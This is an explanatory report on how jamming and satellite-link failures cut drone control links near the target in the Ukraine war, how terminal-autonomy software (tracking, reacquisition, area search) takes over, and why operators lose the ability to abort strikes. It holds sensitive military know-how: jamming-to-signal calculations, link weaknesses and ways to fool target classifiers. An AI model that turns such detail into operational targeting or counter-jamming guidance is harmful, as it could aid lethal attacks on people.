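# Electronic warfare, terminal autonomy and the loss of the chance to abort a strike

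## How a person controls a guided weapon and can call off its attack

The Association of Old Crows' *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) defines electronic warfare as the use of radio waves and the rest of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense, protect and attack. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use it extensively against small attack drones, which pilots on the ground fly by radio. When the radio link fails, the pilot can no longer steer the drone into its target or away from it. One remedy is terminal autonomy, in which the drone completes the terminal phase, from the start of the final approach to impact, without commands from anyone. Some observers conclude that radio jamming will push armies toward weapons that nobody can call off once the final approach begins. Others answer that radio links that better resist jamming, together with stopping rules in the weapon's software, can preserve the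 ability to call off an attack.

The dispute centres on the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot wears a virtual-reality headset, watches live video from the drone and, in the attack version, crashes it into the target. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dates its first battlefield use by both armies to late 2022. Jajcay (2025), who spent six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team, describes the type in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. It has four propellers, a frame seven to 12 inches a side and up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Each sortie uses about $500 in materiel, and the pilot can be as far as 10 kilometres away. His drones had no compass or satellite-navigation receiver, so the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer, writes for West Point's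 Modern War Institute that all but a few drones depend on a human for flight control, navigation, the camera and terminal guidance. The human does all of this over a link to the drone.

### One strike from search to impact

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes in detail an attack by a pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, from a Ukrainian National Guard brigade. Their target was a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border.

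A separate surveillance drone had spotted signs that the Russian team had moved in. The Ukrainians had no weapon in the air at this stage, so they could have stopped the attack by not launching it. The gap between search and strike can be long, though. The New Republic's *Inside the Lives of Ukraine’s Tired, Determined Drone Pilots* describes a unit that found an artillery gun among trees days before it sent a drone to hit it. A good deal can change around a gun in that time.

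Target selection, the decision to attack a particular object or group, happened in two steps. Lipa had been assigned the warehouses when he took off, but the building to hit had not yet been chosen. Until it was, a commander could withdraw the assignment, and either man could decide that the place did not look right.

During the approach the pilot sees what the drone's camera sees and controls its direction, height and speed. He can break off the attack by turning the drone away. Many other things can also end the flight, including a dead battery, a power line, a jammer or a second drone on the same frequency. The pilot has little time to reconsider because, as Jajcay explains, an ordinary FPV drone cannot really hover or linger above a target. At Borysivka the approach ended high over the village, with one of the drone's two cameras pointed at the eastern side of a building. In the last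 check made by a human, Bober compared the image with a digital map and agreed that this was the target, which completed the selection.

In the terminal phase, the pilot of an ordinary drone watches the target through goggles and corrects the dive by hand. Close to the ground, where obstacles block the radio signal, the pilot often loses the connection. Jajcay's team sometimes dealt with this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting inertia carry it the rest of the way. Once the signal is lost, the pilot cannot stop even this simple drone. The no-abort interval, the time before impact during which no human order can stop the weapon, therefore existed before the software that people now blame for it.

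Another pilot had already sent two ordinary drones at the warehouses, and Russian jammers had stopped both. Lipa was flying a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He toggled a switch, and the drone's software took over the dive. On the way down the drone lost its connection with Lipa, kept adjusting its heading and speed, and exploded against an exterior wall. A second drone filmed the hit, but it remained unclear whether the strike harmed any soldiers. Lipa may have been able to take back control after toggling the switch, but only until the connection was lost.

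### Commands go up, pictures come down

*A Comprehensive Approach to Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, describes the basic small drone system as an operator, a remote control, a link and the aircraft. The link has two parts. The control link, or uplink, carries the operator's commands to the weapon, including any order to abort. The video link, or downlink, carries back the camera picture and the weapon's status. *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a university textbook from Kansas State University Libraries, divides the link the same way for unmanned aircraft of every size.

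The two streams are split because steering commands amount to a few numbers at a time, while live video needs a much wider channel. BAE Systems' *Common Data Link* describes the US military's standard link for reconnaissance aircraft, which likewise pairs a wideband downlink for sensor data with an uplink for control. Jajcay's drones had separate hardware for the two links, with a radio receiver for the pilot's inputs and a transmitter for the video. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in one of these two parts.

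The video and control links are separate, so one can fail while the other works. A pilot who loses only the video can still order the drone to turn away, but cannot see what it is about to hit. If only the control link fails, the pilot may watch the drone fly toward the wrong people and be unable to intervene. To call off an attack because of something visible at the target, the pilot needs a working control link and a picture of the target, which may come from another drone's camera.

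Operators most commonly control drones by radio. Some drones instead follow preset waypoints or use a mobile-phone network, and others trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in stronger transmissions so that the receiver cannot read it. *Electronic Warfare*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, distinguishes noise jamming, which raises the background noise across a whole band, from spot jamming, which concentrates the energy on one channel. *Small Drones, Big Problems*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that a 2026 handbook from a US counter-drone task force compares the effect to fog on a road. The aircraft itself is unharmed and can still fly, but what it does next depends on its equipment. Jajcay's drones fell out of the sky when Ukraine's own jammers came on without warning, but the Bumblebee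 at Borysivka flew on. An order to abort travels over the same control link as the steering commands, so a jammer that blocks steering also blocks the order to abort.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. The signals may imitate satellite navigation, so that the drone calculates its position wrongly, or they may imitate the operator. According to a textbook from Kansas State University Libraries, a single deceptive command can make a drone crash, hand it to the enemy or turn it on a friendly target. The textbook's best-known case is Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011, which it attributes to spoofing in one passage, though another leaves open whether Iran used jamming or deception. Satellite spoofing would not have affected Jajcay's drones, which had no satellite navigation receiver. False commands matter for cancellation because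 a weapon that obeys abort orders needs some way to tell a real order from a forged one.

### Selecting, tracking, steering and cancelling

Discussions of "autonomous" drones often conflate four functions. Selecting is choosing what to attack. Tracking is following the chosen object in the camera image as it moves or grows larger; when the weapon tracks an object that an operator has already selected, this is called a target lock. Steering is flying toward the object. Cancelling is ending the attack before impact. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) similarly divides a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, and notes that a precision-guided munition can have autonomous mobility and triggering without any autonomy in targeting. The paper treats the operator's power to override separately, as a form of human control, which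 is sensible because an operator can have or lose that power regardless of how the other functions work.

People's reactions to early Ukrainian videos of "automated" strikes show this confusion. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* judged the claims a bit overblown, because the footage showed an autopilot holding a drone on course after its command link had degraded or broken, which is steering, perhaps with some tracking. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists target recognition, target tracking and last-mile navigation as distinct functions and calls Ukraine's use of AI partial. Small Wars Journal (2026) does relay a claim by a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that drones in a test selected and struck targets with no human oversight.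 Kyiv has not confirmed it.

Software can do the tracking and steering while a person keeps the power to cancel. The New York Times watched a trial of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. The test pilot placed a cursor over a moving car, engaged the lock and lifted his hands from the controls, and the drone dived at the car by itself. Just before impact he switched back to manual flight and banked away, then let it dive and overrode it a second time. The conditions were easy, with daylight, a slow car, an unobstructed view and, most importantly, a working link. If the link is lost, the same drone flies on, as the Bumblebee did. Early Underdog modules could fly the last 400 metres alone, and by summer 2025 that distance had grown to 2,000 metres. At 45 miles an hour, the top of the range that Inside Unmanned Systems gives for small drones,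 those distances take about 20 and 100 seconds, though a diving attack drone may well be faster.

The opposite combination, in which a person selects the target but cannot recall the weapon, is decades old. The Javelin, an anti-tank missile that one soldier can carry, has been in full-rate production since 1994. According to Lockheed Martin, one of its two makers, the gunner places a cursor over the selected target and the missile locks on before it leaves the tube. After launch it guides itself "without external commands" over distances of up to 4,000 metres, according to a company data sheet. The company presents this as protection for the gunner, who can fire and leave at once. This implies that a gunner who has second thoughts while the missile is in the air cannot send it a command to abort, though the data sheet does not state this.

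| Weapon | Who selects | Who tracks and steers | Can a person still cancel in the terminal phase? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPV drone under manual control | Pilot | Pilot | Yes, while the control link works |
| Drone with target lock, link working (Underdog trial) | Pilot | Software | Yes |
| Drone with target lock, link lost (Borysivka) | Pilot and navigator | Software | No |
| Javelin missile | Gunner | Missile | No |

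A human selects the target in every row, so a rule that only demands human selection would treat all four weapons alike.

### Recall, onboard abort and failure

A recall is an abort that a person orders after launch, and some manufacturers advertise this ability. The Switchblade is an American loitering munition, a small missile that can circle while its operator looks for a target through its camera. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* notes that the operator can call off a strike if the situation changes, which the manufacturer, AeroVironment, calls a "wave-off". A company release, ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), says the operator can cancel "within seconds of impact". AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* product page says the operator can cancel at any time and then attack the same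 target or another one. Both of these are the manufacturer's claims, and a wave-off depends on the operator's command reaching the weapon.

A weapon can also end an attack itself under rules that people set before launch, known as onboard abort logic. Firlej and Taeihagh find a requirement of this kind in the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should either terminate it or seek further input from the operator. If the weapon has lost its link to the operator, it cannot seek input, so termination is the only one of these options left.

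An attack can also end because the weapon fails. Jajcay kept statistics on his team's sorties with cheap analogue drones in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of them, and in about 10 percent the drone reached its target but the warhead did not go off. Only 43 percent ended in a successful hit. These figures cover only one team. Many of the failures spared the people under attack, but none was an abort, because no person or rule had selected those attacks to be stopped. Jamming can stop a justified attack as readily as a mistaken one, and the drone falls with its explosive wherever it happens to be.

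An operator may want to call off an attack for three reasons. The operator may have misidentified the target, and see at close range that what looked like a military truck from 200 feet is an ambulance. The scene may have changed since the operator selected the target, as when a family walks up to a correctly identified truck. Or someone may have withdrawn the decision to attack, perhaps because a commander has learned that friendly troops have reached the target or because a ceasefire has begun.

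The first two reasons are, in principle, visible at the target. A pilot can see them over the video link, and software might detect some of them with nobody watching. A withdrawn decision can't be detected by the camera or any other onboard sensor, so the weapon has to receive a message from outside. The most a designer can do in advance is choose the link-loss default, which is what the weapon does when it stops receiving its operator's signal.

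Does jamming that cuts the control link in the terminal phase push militaries toward weapons that finish the attack alone and that no one can call off? Or can more resilient links and onboard abort logic still allow an attack to be cancelled, and if so, for which of the three reasons to abort?

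## Why radio links fail near the target

The receiver on a drone picks up everything on its frequency at once, the pilot's commands along with any jamming. Whether it can read the commands depends largely on how strong the jamming is compared with them. Engineers call this comparison the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. For equal antennas in free space, with no ground or obstacles to affect the signals, it comes to:

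J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

Both distances are measured from the drone, because it carries the receiver. They are squared because a radio signal spreads out as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away collects only a quarter of the power. Lecture slides from the U.S. Air Force Academy give the same formula inverted, as signal over jamming, and note that jamming is more effective when the jammer is closer to the receiver.

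The jamming-to-signal ratio can change by a factor of several hundred thousand during a single flight, so engineers state it in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio. At 0 dB the jamming and the operator's signal are equally strong. At 10 dB the jamming is ten times as strong as the signal, and at 20 dB it is a hundred times as strong. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 3 dB. A negative value means the signal is stronger.

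Suppose a jammer at the target and an operator 10 kilometres away radiate equal power, and the drone flies straight from the operator to the target. Halfway there, the jamming and the operator's signal are equally strong, so J/S is 0 dB. When the drone is 1 kilometre from the jammer, it is nine times as far from the operator, so the jamming is 81 times as strong as the signal and J/S is about 19 dB. At 100 metres, J/S is about 40 dB. To match a one-watt jammer at that point, the operator would need a transmitter of almost 10 kilowatts.

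An order to abort is therefore least likely to arrive in the last seconds, when the pilot has the closest view of the target and the best chance of noticing a mistake.

An attack drone's radio link becomes easier to jam as the drone flies away from its operator and toward the jammer. Radar jamming becomes less effective as the target aircraft approaches. As the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains, a radar's signal has to reach the aircraft and come back, while the signal from the aircraft's own jammer travels only one way. The jammer therefore loses its advantage as the aircraft gets closer, until the radar "burns through" the jamming and detects the aircraft again. A radio link can also burn through jamming, but only if its two ends are close enough together. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) works through a case with two ground radios three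 kilometres apart and a jammer four kilometres from one of them. The jamming at that radio is about 3 dB stronger than the signal, and the other radio would have to come within about 2.5 kilometres for its signal to match the jamming. With the jammer a kilometre closer, that distance shrinks to 1.9 kilometres.

### How far the example holds

A link can keep working above 0 dB. The Academy's slides include an exercise with a radio-guided missile whose receiver works as long as the signal is at least 6 percent as strong as the jamming, which corresponds to a J/S of about 12 dB. With that receiver, the drone in the example would keep its link until it was about 2 kilometres from the target. At 45 miles an hour, the no-abort interval would be about 100 seconds, compared with more than four minutes if the link failed at 0 dB. How much jamming a receiver tolerates depends on how the transmitter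 encodes information in the radio wave, and some techniques raise the tolerance a good deal.

Only the jamming power that falls inside the receiver's channel affects the link, and a jammer that has to cover ten times the bandwidth puts roughly a tenth of its power into that channel, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy. In the example, this lowers every figure by 10 dB and moves the point of equal strength from 5 kilometres to about 2.4. At 100 metres, the jamming would still be a thousand times as strong as the signal.

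The steep rise near impact depends on where the jammer stands. If it is 2 kilometres to one side of the target, J/S at impact is only about 14 dB. If the drone passes over a jammer 3 kilometres short of the target, J/S peaks there and falls back to about 10 dB by impact, so a pilot with a tolerant receiver might regain control before the drone hits. The example therefore best fits a target with its own jammer. Jajcay describes small portable jammers of this kind on the Ukrainian side, where infantry and individual vehicles often carried them and troops switched them on when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was.

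### The video link fails at the other end

A jammer affects only receivers, and the video link's receiver is on the ground with the operator. Adamy (2004) explains in *EW 102*, a standard textbook, that to jam a drone's downlink, the jammer's signal must reach the ground station. As the drone flies farther from its operator, the video signal at the station weakens, but the jamming from a jammer at the target stays the same because its distance to the station does not change.

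The table applies the formula to both links, again with equal power for every transmitter.

| Drone's distance from the jammer | Time to impact at 45 mph | J/S on the control link, at the drone | J/S on the video link, at the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 km | 7.5 minutes | −19 dB | −20 dB |
| 5 km | 4 minutes | 0 dB | −6 dB |
| 2 km | 100 seconds | 12 dB | −2 dB |
| 1 km | 50 seconds | 19 dB | −1 dB |
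| 100 m | 5 seconds | 40 dB | just under 0 dB |

Over the second half of the flight, the control link worsens by 40 dB and the video link by 6 dB. Warrington distinguishes three states of a jammed link, depending on whether signals get through in both directions, one, or neither. In this example, only the video gets through at the end of the flight, provided its receiver can tolerate jamming almost as strong as the signal.

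A ground-based jammer needs a line of sight to the receiver it is jamming, so it may not reach the operator's station. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* (2023) reports that Ukrainian soldiers put Starlink dishes in holes in the ground so that Russian jamming would pass overhead. But terrain that shields the operator from the jammer can also block the drone's video once the drone descends to the height of its target.

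As a drone descends, the curve of the earth and obstacles on the ground become more likely to block its radio link. A common rule of thumb is that the curve blocks the signal when the distance between two antennas, in kilometres, exceeds about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. With the operator's antenna at 2 metres, that limit is about 47 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres and about 12 kilometres for a drone at 2 metres. Over flat ground, a 10-kilometre link to the lower drone would just work. Hills, trees and houses can block it at shorter distances, and Jajcay reports that his team sometimes could not attack a target because it was behind a tall building or hill.

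Even with a clear line of sight, a signal close to the ground fades faster than the simple formula predicts. Reflection from the ground makes it fall with roughly the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance weakens it by 12 dB instead of 6. In Warrington's version of the formula, signal strength also depends on height, and a drone that drops from 20 metres to 2 loses 20 dB, or 99 percent of the signal it exchanges with a distant operator. For antennas below about five metres, at the frequencies he considers, the fourth-power loss begins at around a kilometre. It therefore weakens the link to an operator 10 kilometres away but hardly affects the signal from a jammer a few hundred metres from the drone. For a low approach, the free-space figures in the table are therefore too favourable to the control link. A US Army manual from 1992, quoted in *Exposing UAS Vulnerabilities via Electronic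 Warfare (EW)*, adjusts for terrain more roughly, by replacing the square of the distance with a power that ranges from 2 over level ground that conducts well to 5 over very rough ground that conducts poorly.

The two links tend to fail for different reasons. A jammer at the target interferes with the control link more strongly as the drone approaches, while the drone's descent behind obstacles weakens both links. Jammers can also cut the video. In 2023 a Reuters team sat with a Ukrainian crew whose reconnaissance drone was watching a Russian radar as a rocket flew toward it (Glas Amerike, *Rat dronovima u Ukrajini*). Russian jamming cut the video about a minute before the expected impact. When the picture returned roughly a minute later, the crew saw a smoking military vehicle about 50 metres from the radar, speeding toward safety. The drone survived and flew home. If the crew had needed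 to abort a strike during that minute, they would have had no video on which to base the decision.

### Links that fail without a jammer

Some links fail because of how the drone flies. Operators control the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, through an onboard Starlink terminal. Steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes make its antenna lose the satellite, according to UNIAN's account of an August 2026 Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. The antenna carries both commands and video, so the operator loses both at once, even without enemy interference. Zhluktenko said that operators often lose the signal before the hit, both because of Russian jamming and because of the way many drones are built. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta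 el objetivo*, which draws on the same interview, places the loss shortly before impact.

A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Neither account includes the share of them that lost the link while diving.

The company that runs a satellite network can also cut or limit the connection. In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian drones on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their links in flight. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, drones flying faster than 160 kilometres an hour lost the connection, drifted and crashed. The limit eased in late October but returned over Russian-occupied territory in early November. Some units reported losing the link at speeds as low as 90 kilometres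 an hour, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. CBS traced the restrictions to a decision by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX operates the network. Musk denies this and says the US military sets any limits.

A speed limit on the radio link can cut it near the target, much as a jammer would. A later UNIAN report gives the Hornet's cruising speed as 100 to 120 kilometres an hour, and Militarnyi's *American Hornet* gives its top speed in a dive as 200. On those figures, a Hornet could stay under the 160-kilometre-an-hour limit until its final dive and then lose its link. Báo Mới's *Máy bay không người lái Ukraine 'rụng như sung'* (2026) describes a similar loss during an attack on Russian air defences in Crimea, where Ukrainian pilots lost their video completely and had to rely on automatic flight.

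SpaceX had blocked Russian units from using Starlink months earlier, on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that this was already weakening Russian strikes on supply lines at longer ranges. Connections can also fail without anyone deciding to cut them. When Starlink failed in parts of North America on 18 August 2025, two dozen US Navy drones drifted at sea for almost an hour, according to heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path*.

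Ordinary radio drones also interfere with each other. Jajcay reports that in busy parts of the front, as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a team might wait half an hour for one to come free. Interference from other drones, friendly or hostile, ended at least 3 percent of his team's missions, and unannounced jamming by their own side ended about another 3 percent.

### How much jamming there is in Ukraine

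Jamming is widespread along the front, but it doesn't cover every place and frequency. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023 most FPV drones used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread across a range from 300–400 to 1,200 megahertz. Covering that range takes many more jammers, and Molloy finds persistent gaps in coverage along the front. This is the formula's bandwidth problem on the scale of a whole front. A drone may keep its link in one sector and lose it in the next, or get through on one frequency where another would fail.

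Jajcay's figure of 31 percent of sorties lost to enemy jamming is still the most useful loss rate because it is a first-hand count. His commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the figure. His team also turned down some missions because of interference, and leaving those out of the count lowered it. Many drones have since moved from analogue to digital links that hop between frequencies, as Molloy describes, so the share for 2026 could be quite different.

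Some sources give higher figures with much less evidence. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* relies on a Russian anti-drone commander's remark that only 10 of 100 drones reach their target. He had good reason to praise his own side's work, and he blamed differences in ground height as well as jamming, but the headline mentions only electronic warfare. New America wrote in December 2023 that Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 drones a month, mostly to electronic attack, but gave no source. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* concerns Russia's Shahed-type drones, long-range weapons that mostly navigate by satellite to a fixed target, so the figure is weak evidence about control links.

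None of these figures separates drones that lost the link in the terminal phase from drones that lost it on the way, and that breakdown matters most for the chance to abort. The closest substitute is Zhluktenko's "often", which is his personal impression.

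## What terminal autonomy is and which decisions it takes over

A drone that loses its control link near the target may fall to the ground, hold its last course or use its own software to finish the attack. VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine, can hold the course or finish the attack. Its pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area but makes no choice about the target. A separate lock function steers the drone into an object the pilot has marked. Other weapons look for an object themselves.

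The table sorts such weapons into four grades by what the software decides.

| Grade | What the software does | What a person has chosen | Does that choice still govern the attack once the link is gone? | Can a person recall the weapon once the link is gone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Tracking | Follows an object that the operator has marked | The individual object | Yes, while the lock stays on it | No |
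| (b) Reacquisition | Loses sight of the marked object and finds it again | The individual object | Only if the software finds the right one | No |
| (c) Area search | Searches a set area for a class of target named before launch | The class and the area | Only as a description | No |
| (d) Free selection | Picks one object among several possible targets | No individual object | No | No |

Area search becomes free selection when several objects fit the description. An officer who sends a drone to find the only radar on a hill has in effect chosen that radar. If the officer sends the drone to find a truck on a busy supply road, the software chooses which truck.

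The last column is the same for every grade because recall depends on the link, not the software. But the grades differ in when the no-abort interval can begin. With tracking, the pilot needs one link to see the object and another to send the mark, so both have to work until the lock. A weapon built for area search can fly without any link from launch, so its no-abort interval can last the whole flight.

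At least one maker, the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, advertises a module that takes over when jamming cuts communication and can also abort a mission in mid-flight, the Kyiv Post reports. The announcement doesn't specify whether the pilot or the software orders the abort, but a pilot could do so only while the link still worked.

### Tracking, recognition and map matching

Image tracking can work without identifying the target. The pilot puts a box around something on the screen, the software looks for the same patch in each new frame, and the autopilot steers to keep the patch centred. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. The lock can fail when the patch changes, for example when a vehicle drives into shadow or behind trees.

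Recognition relies on a classifier, a neural network that developers train on many labelled pictures until it can sort new ones into the same categories. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the network in TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's founder, told the Kyiv Independent that his drones can now recognise a target as it passes through shadows or treelines, where a lock on pixels alone would be less reliable.

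This improvement to the lock also brings area search closer, because software that can find a marked truck again after trees have hidden it already has most of the capabilities required to find a truck that nobody has marked.

The categories are coarse, however. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a human, but that nobody has worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One reason is that most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. An officer ordering an area search can therefore only name a class that looks distinct on camera. That may include "truck", but not "truck carrying ammunition" if a tarpaulin covers the load.

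Map matching software works out a drone's position without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Ukrainian long-range drones use it to follow routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, according to CSIS. Map matching does not choose a target, but area search may depend on it, because a drone that has its position wrong will search the wrong area. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could endanger friendly forces or civilians. For this reason, he expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area.

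### How far and how well the software can see

Most published figures come from the makers, who have products to sell. The table gives those that NPR, the Kyiv Post and CSIS report.

| Module | Distance from which it can lock on or take over | Fastest target it can follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFL-1 | 500 m | Not given |
| TAF Drones "last mile" | 500 m for a stationary target, 150 m for a moving one | 60 km/h |
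| ZIR | 1 km | 64 km/h |
| VGI-9 | Not given | 80 km/h |

CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and the range in the best conditions at 2 kilometres. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. He said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble homing in on moving targets.

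Both accounts may be right, because the range depends heavily on the camera. Suppose a camera has 640 pixels across a 90-degree view. At 500 metres the view is a kilometre wide, and a truck six metres long covers about four pixels, which is very little for a classifier. At 150 metres the truck covers about 13 pixels. A zoom lens puts more pixels on the truck but shows less of its surroundings.

A lock is most useful against jamming if the pilot can set it before the drone enters the jammer's range. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A lock set at 500 metres would start outside that radius. By TAF's figures, a lock on a moving vehicle would start well inside it, so a moving vehicle with its own jammer on might still be safe from that module.

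Weather and deception shorten the range further. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense cities as problems for recognition. It credits the software with detecting decoys that deceive the human eye, but it also lists inflatable tanks among the things that confuse it. Ukraine's defence ministry claims its systems distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Russian crews have painted zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the classifiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Neither account gives an error rate, so it's hard to know how often the software is fooled.

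### Where real weapons fall on the scale

The evidence is firmest for tracking, because reporters have watched it work. In a field outside Kyiv, NPR saw a pilot select a car moving along a dirt road, wait for a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew to the car by itself. Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia* describes an earlier test of the company's drones, in which the drone locked on to a parked or passing Lada from 100 metres above and came within two metres without hitting it. Neither report mentions jamming during the test. Evidence from combat comes from the Bumblebee strike at Borysivka and from Zhluktenko's account, relayed in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, that many Ukrainian drones keep pursuing a marked target after the operator loses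 control.

TFL-1 therefore belongs under tracking, with some ability to reacquire a lost target. The company's head of testing told NPR that humans select the target. That is how the company has people use the module today, but it was already testing automatic targeting when it spoke to CSIS.

Reacquisition can also happen over a much greater distance. In a test reported by the Kyiv Independent, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a particular car from every angle, and a cheap attack drone then used the pictures to look for it. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually found the car without the operators intervening. A person still chose the specific car, perhaps a hundred kilometres away, but nobody would know if a family had got into it after the photographs were taken.

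#### The handover in a target grid

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described a further step towards autonomy for drones that strike up to 200 kilometres behind the front. As Euromaidan Press relays it, an operator flies the drone to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The software searches the camera image for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a valid target and steers the drone into its dive.

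This is area search unless a person has to approve the marker, in which case it is tracking with some help. The ministry does not make clear whether approval is required, or give the size of the grid, though a square with one depot in it gives the software far fewer targets to choose from than one with a stretch of highway. The evidence is a government's description of its own weapons, without an outside observer. Zhluktenko says the Hornet, a drone of the same mid-range type, follows a target that a human has chosen, so practice may vary by drone or unit.

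The earlier CSIS study describes an even more cautious arrangement for the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit Russian oil refineries more than 1,000 kilometres away. It flies parts of the route autonomously, but its final approach is mainly manual, so a longer range does not necessarily mean a higher grade of autonomy.

#### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones smuggled close to the airfields in trucks. Ukraine claims to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software could identify and prioritise targets and could adjust the flight path if the signal was lost. Dnes.bg reports that, according to Ukraine, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and set off their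 warheads automatically when they detected their targets.

The operation therefore seems to span two grades of autonomy, with operators selecting targets while the link worked and drones falling back on something close to area search when it failed. Nobody has published how many drones finished their attacks in the fallback mode. The task was also unusually easy for software, because the targets were large aircraft parked in the open on military airfields that Ukraine had chosen in advance.

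#### Russia's V2U and the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that first appeared in combat in February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence says the drone's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). If that is correct, the V2U belongs under area search or free selection.

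Recovered V2U drones contained a camera, a large store for map images and an Nvidia computer able to run a classifier. This hardware shows that the V2U could select targets, but not that it does. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says autonomous engagement depends on effective training of the models and expects "a lot of nuance" in the intelligence assessment. A pilot can also fly the V2U by hand over the mobile-phone network, using its modem and Ukrainian SIM card, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

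Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who works with the military, said that in May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. The Long War Journal assumes that the drones identified the targets themselves and offers two explanations. The software may have failed to tell civilian targets from military ones, or its makers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers use them too. A pilot could also have chosen the targets through the drones' phone link.

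The evidence is better for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, the drone selected its exact target on its own, most likely propane tanks, but hit a wall on the way. Ukrainian officials said that the drone's computer was not encrypted and that they could tell from its code what it had been trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The interpretation of the code still depends on statements by Ukrainian officials and experts.

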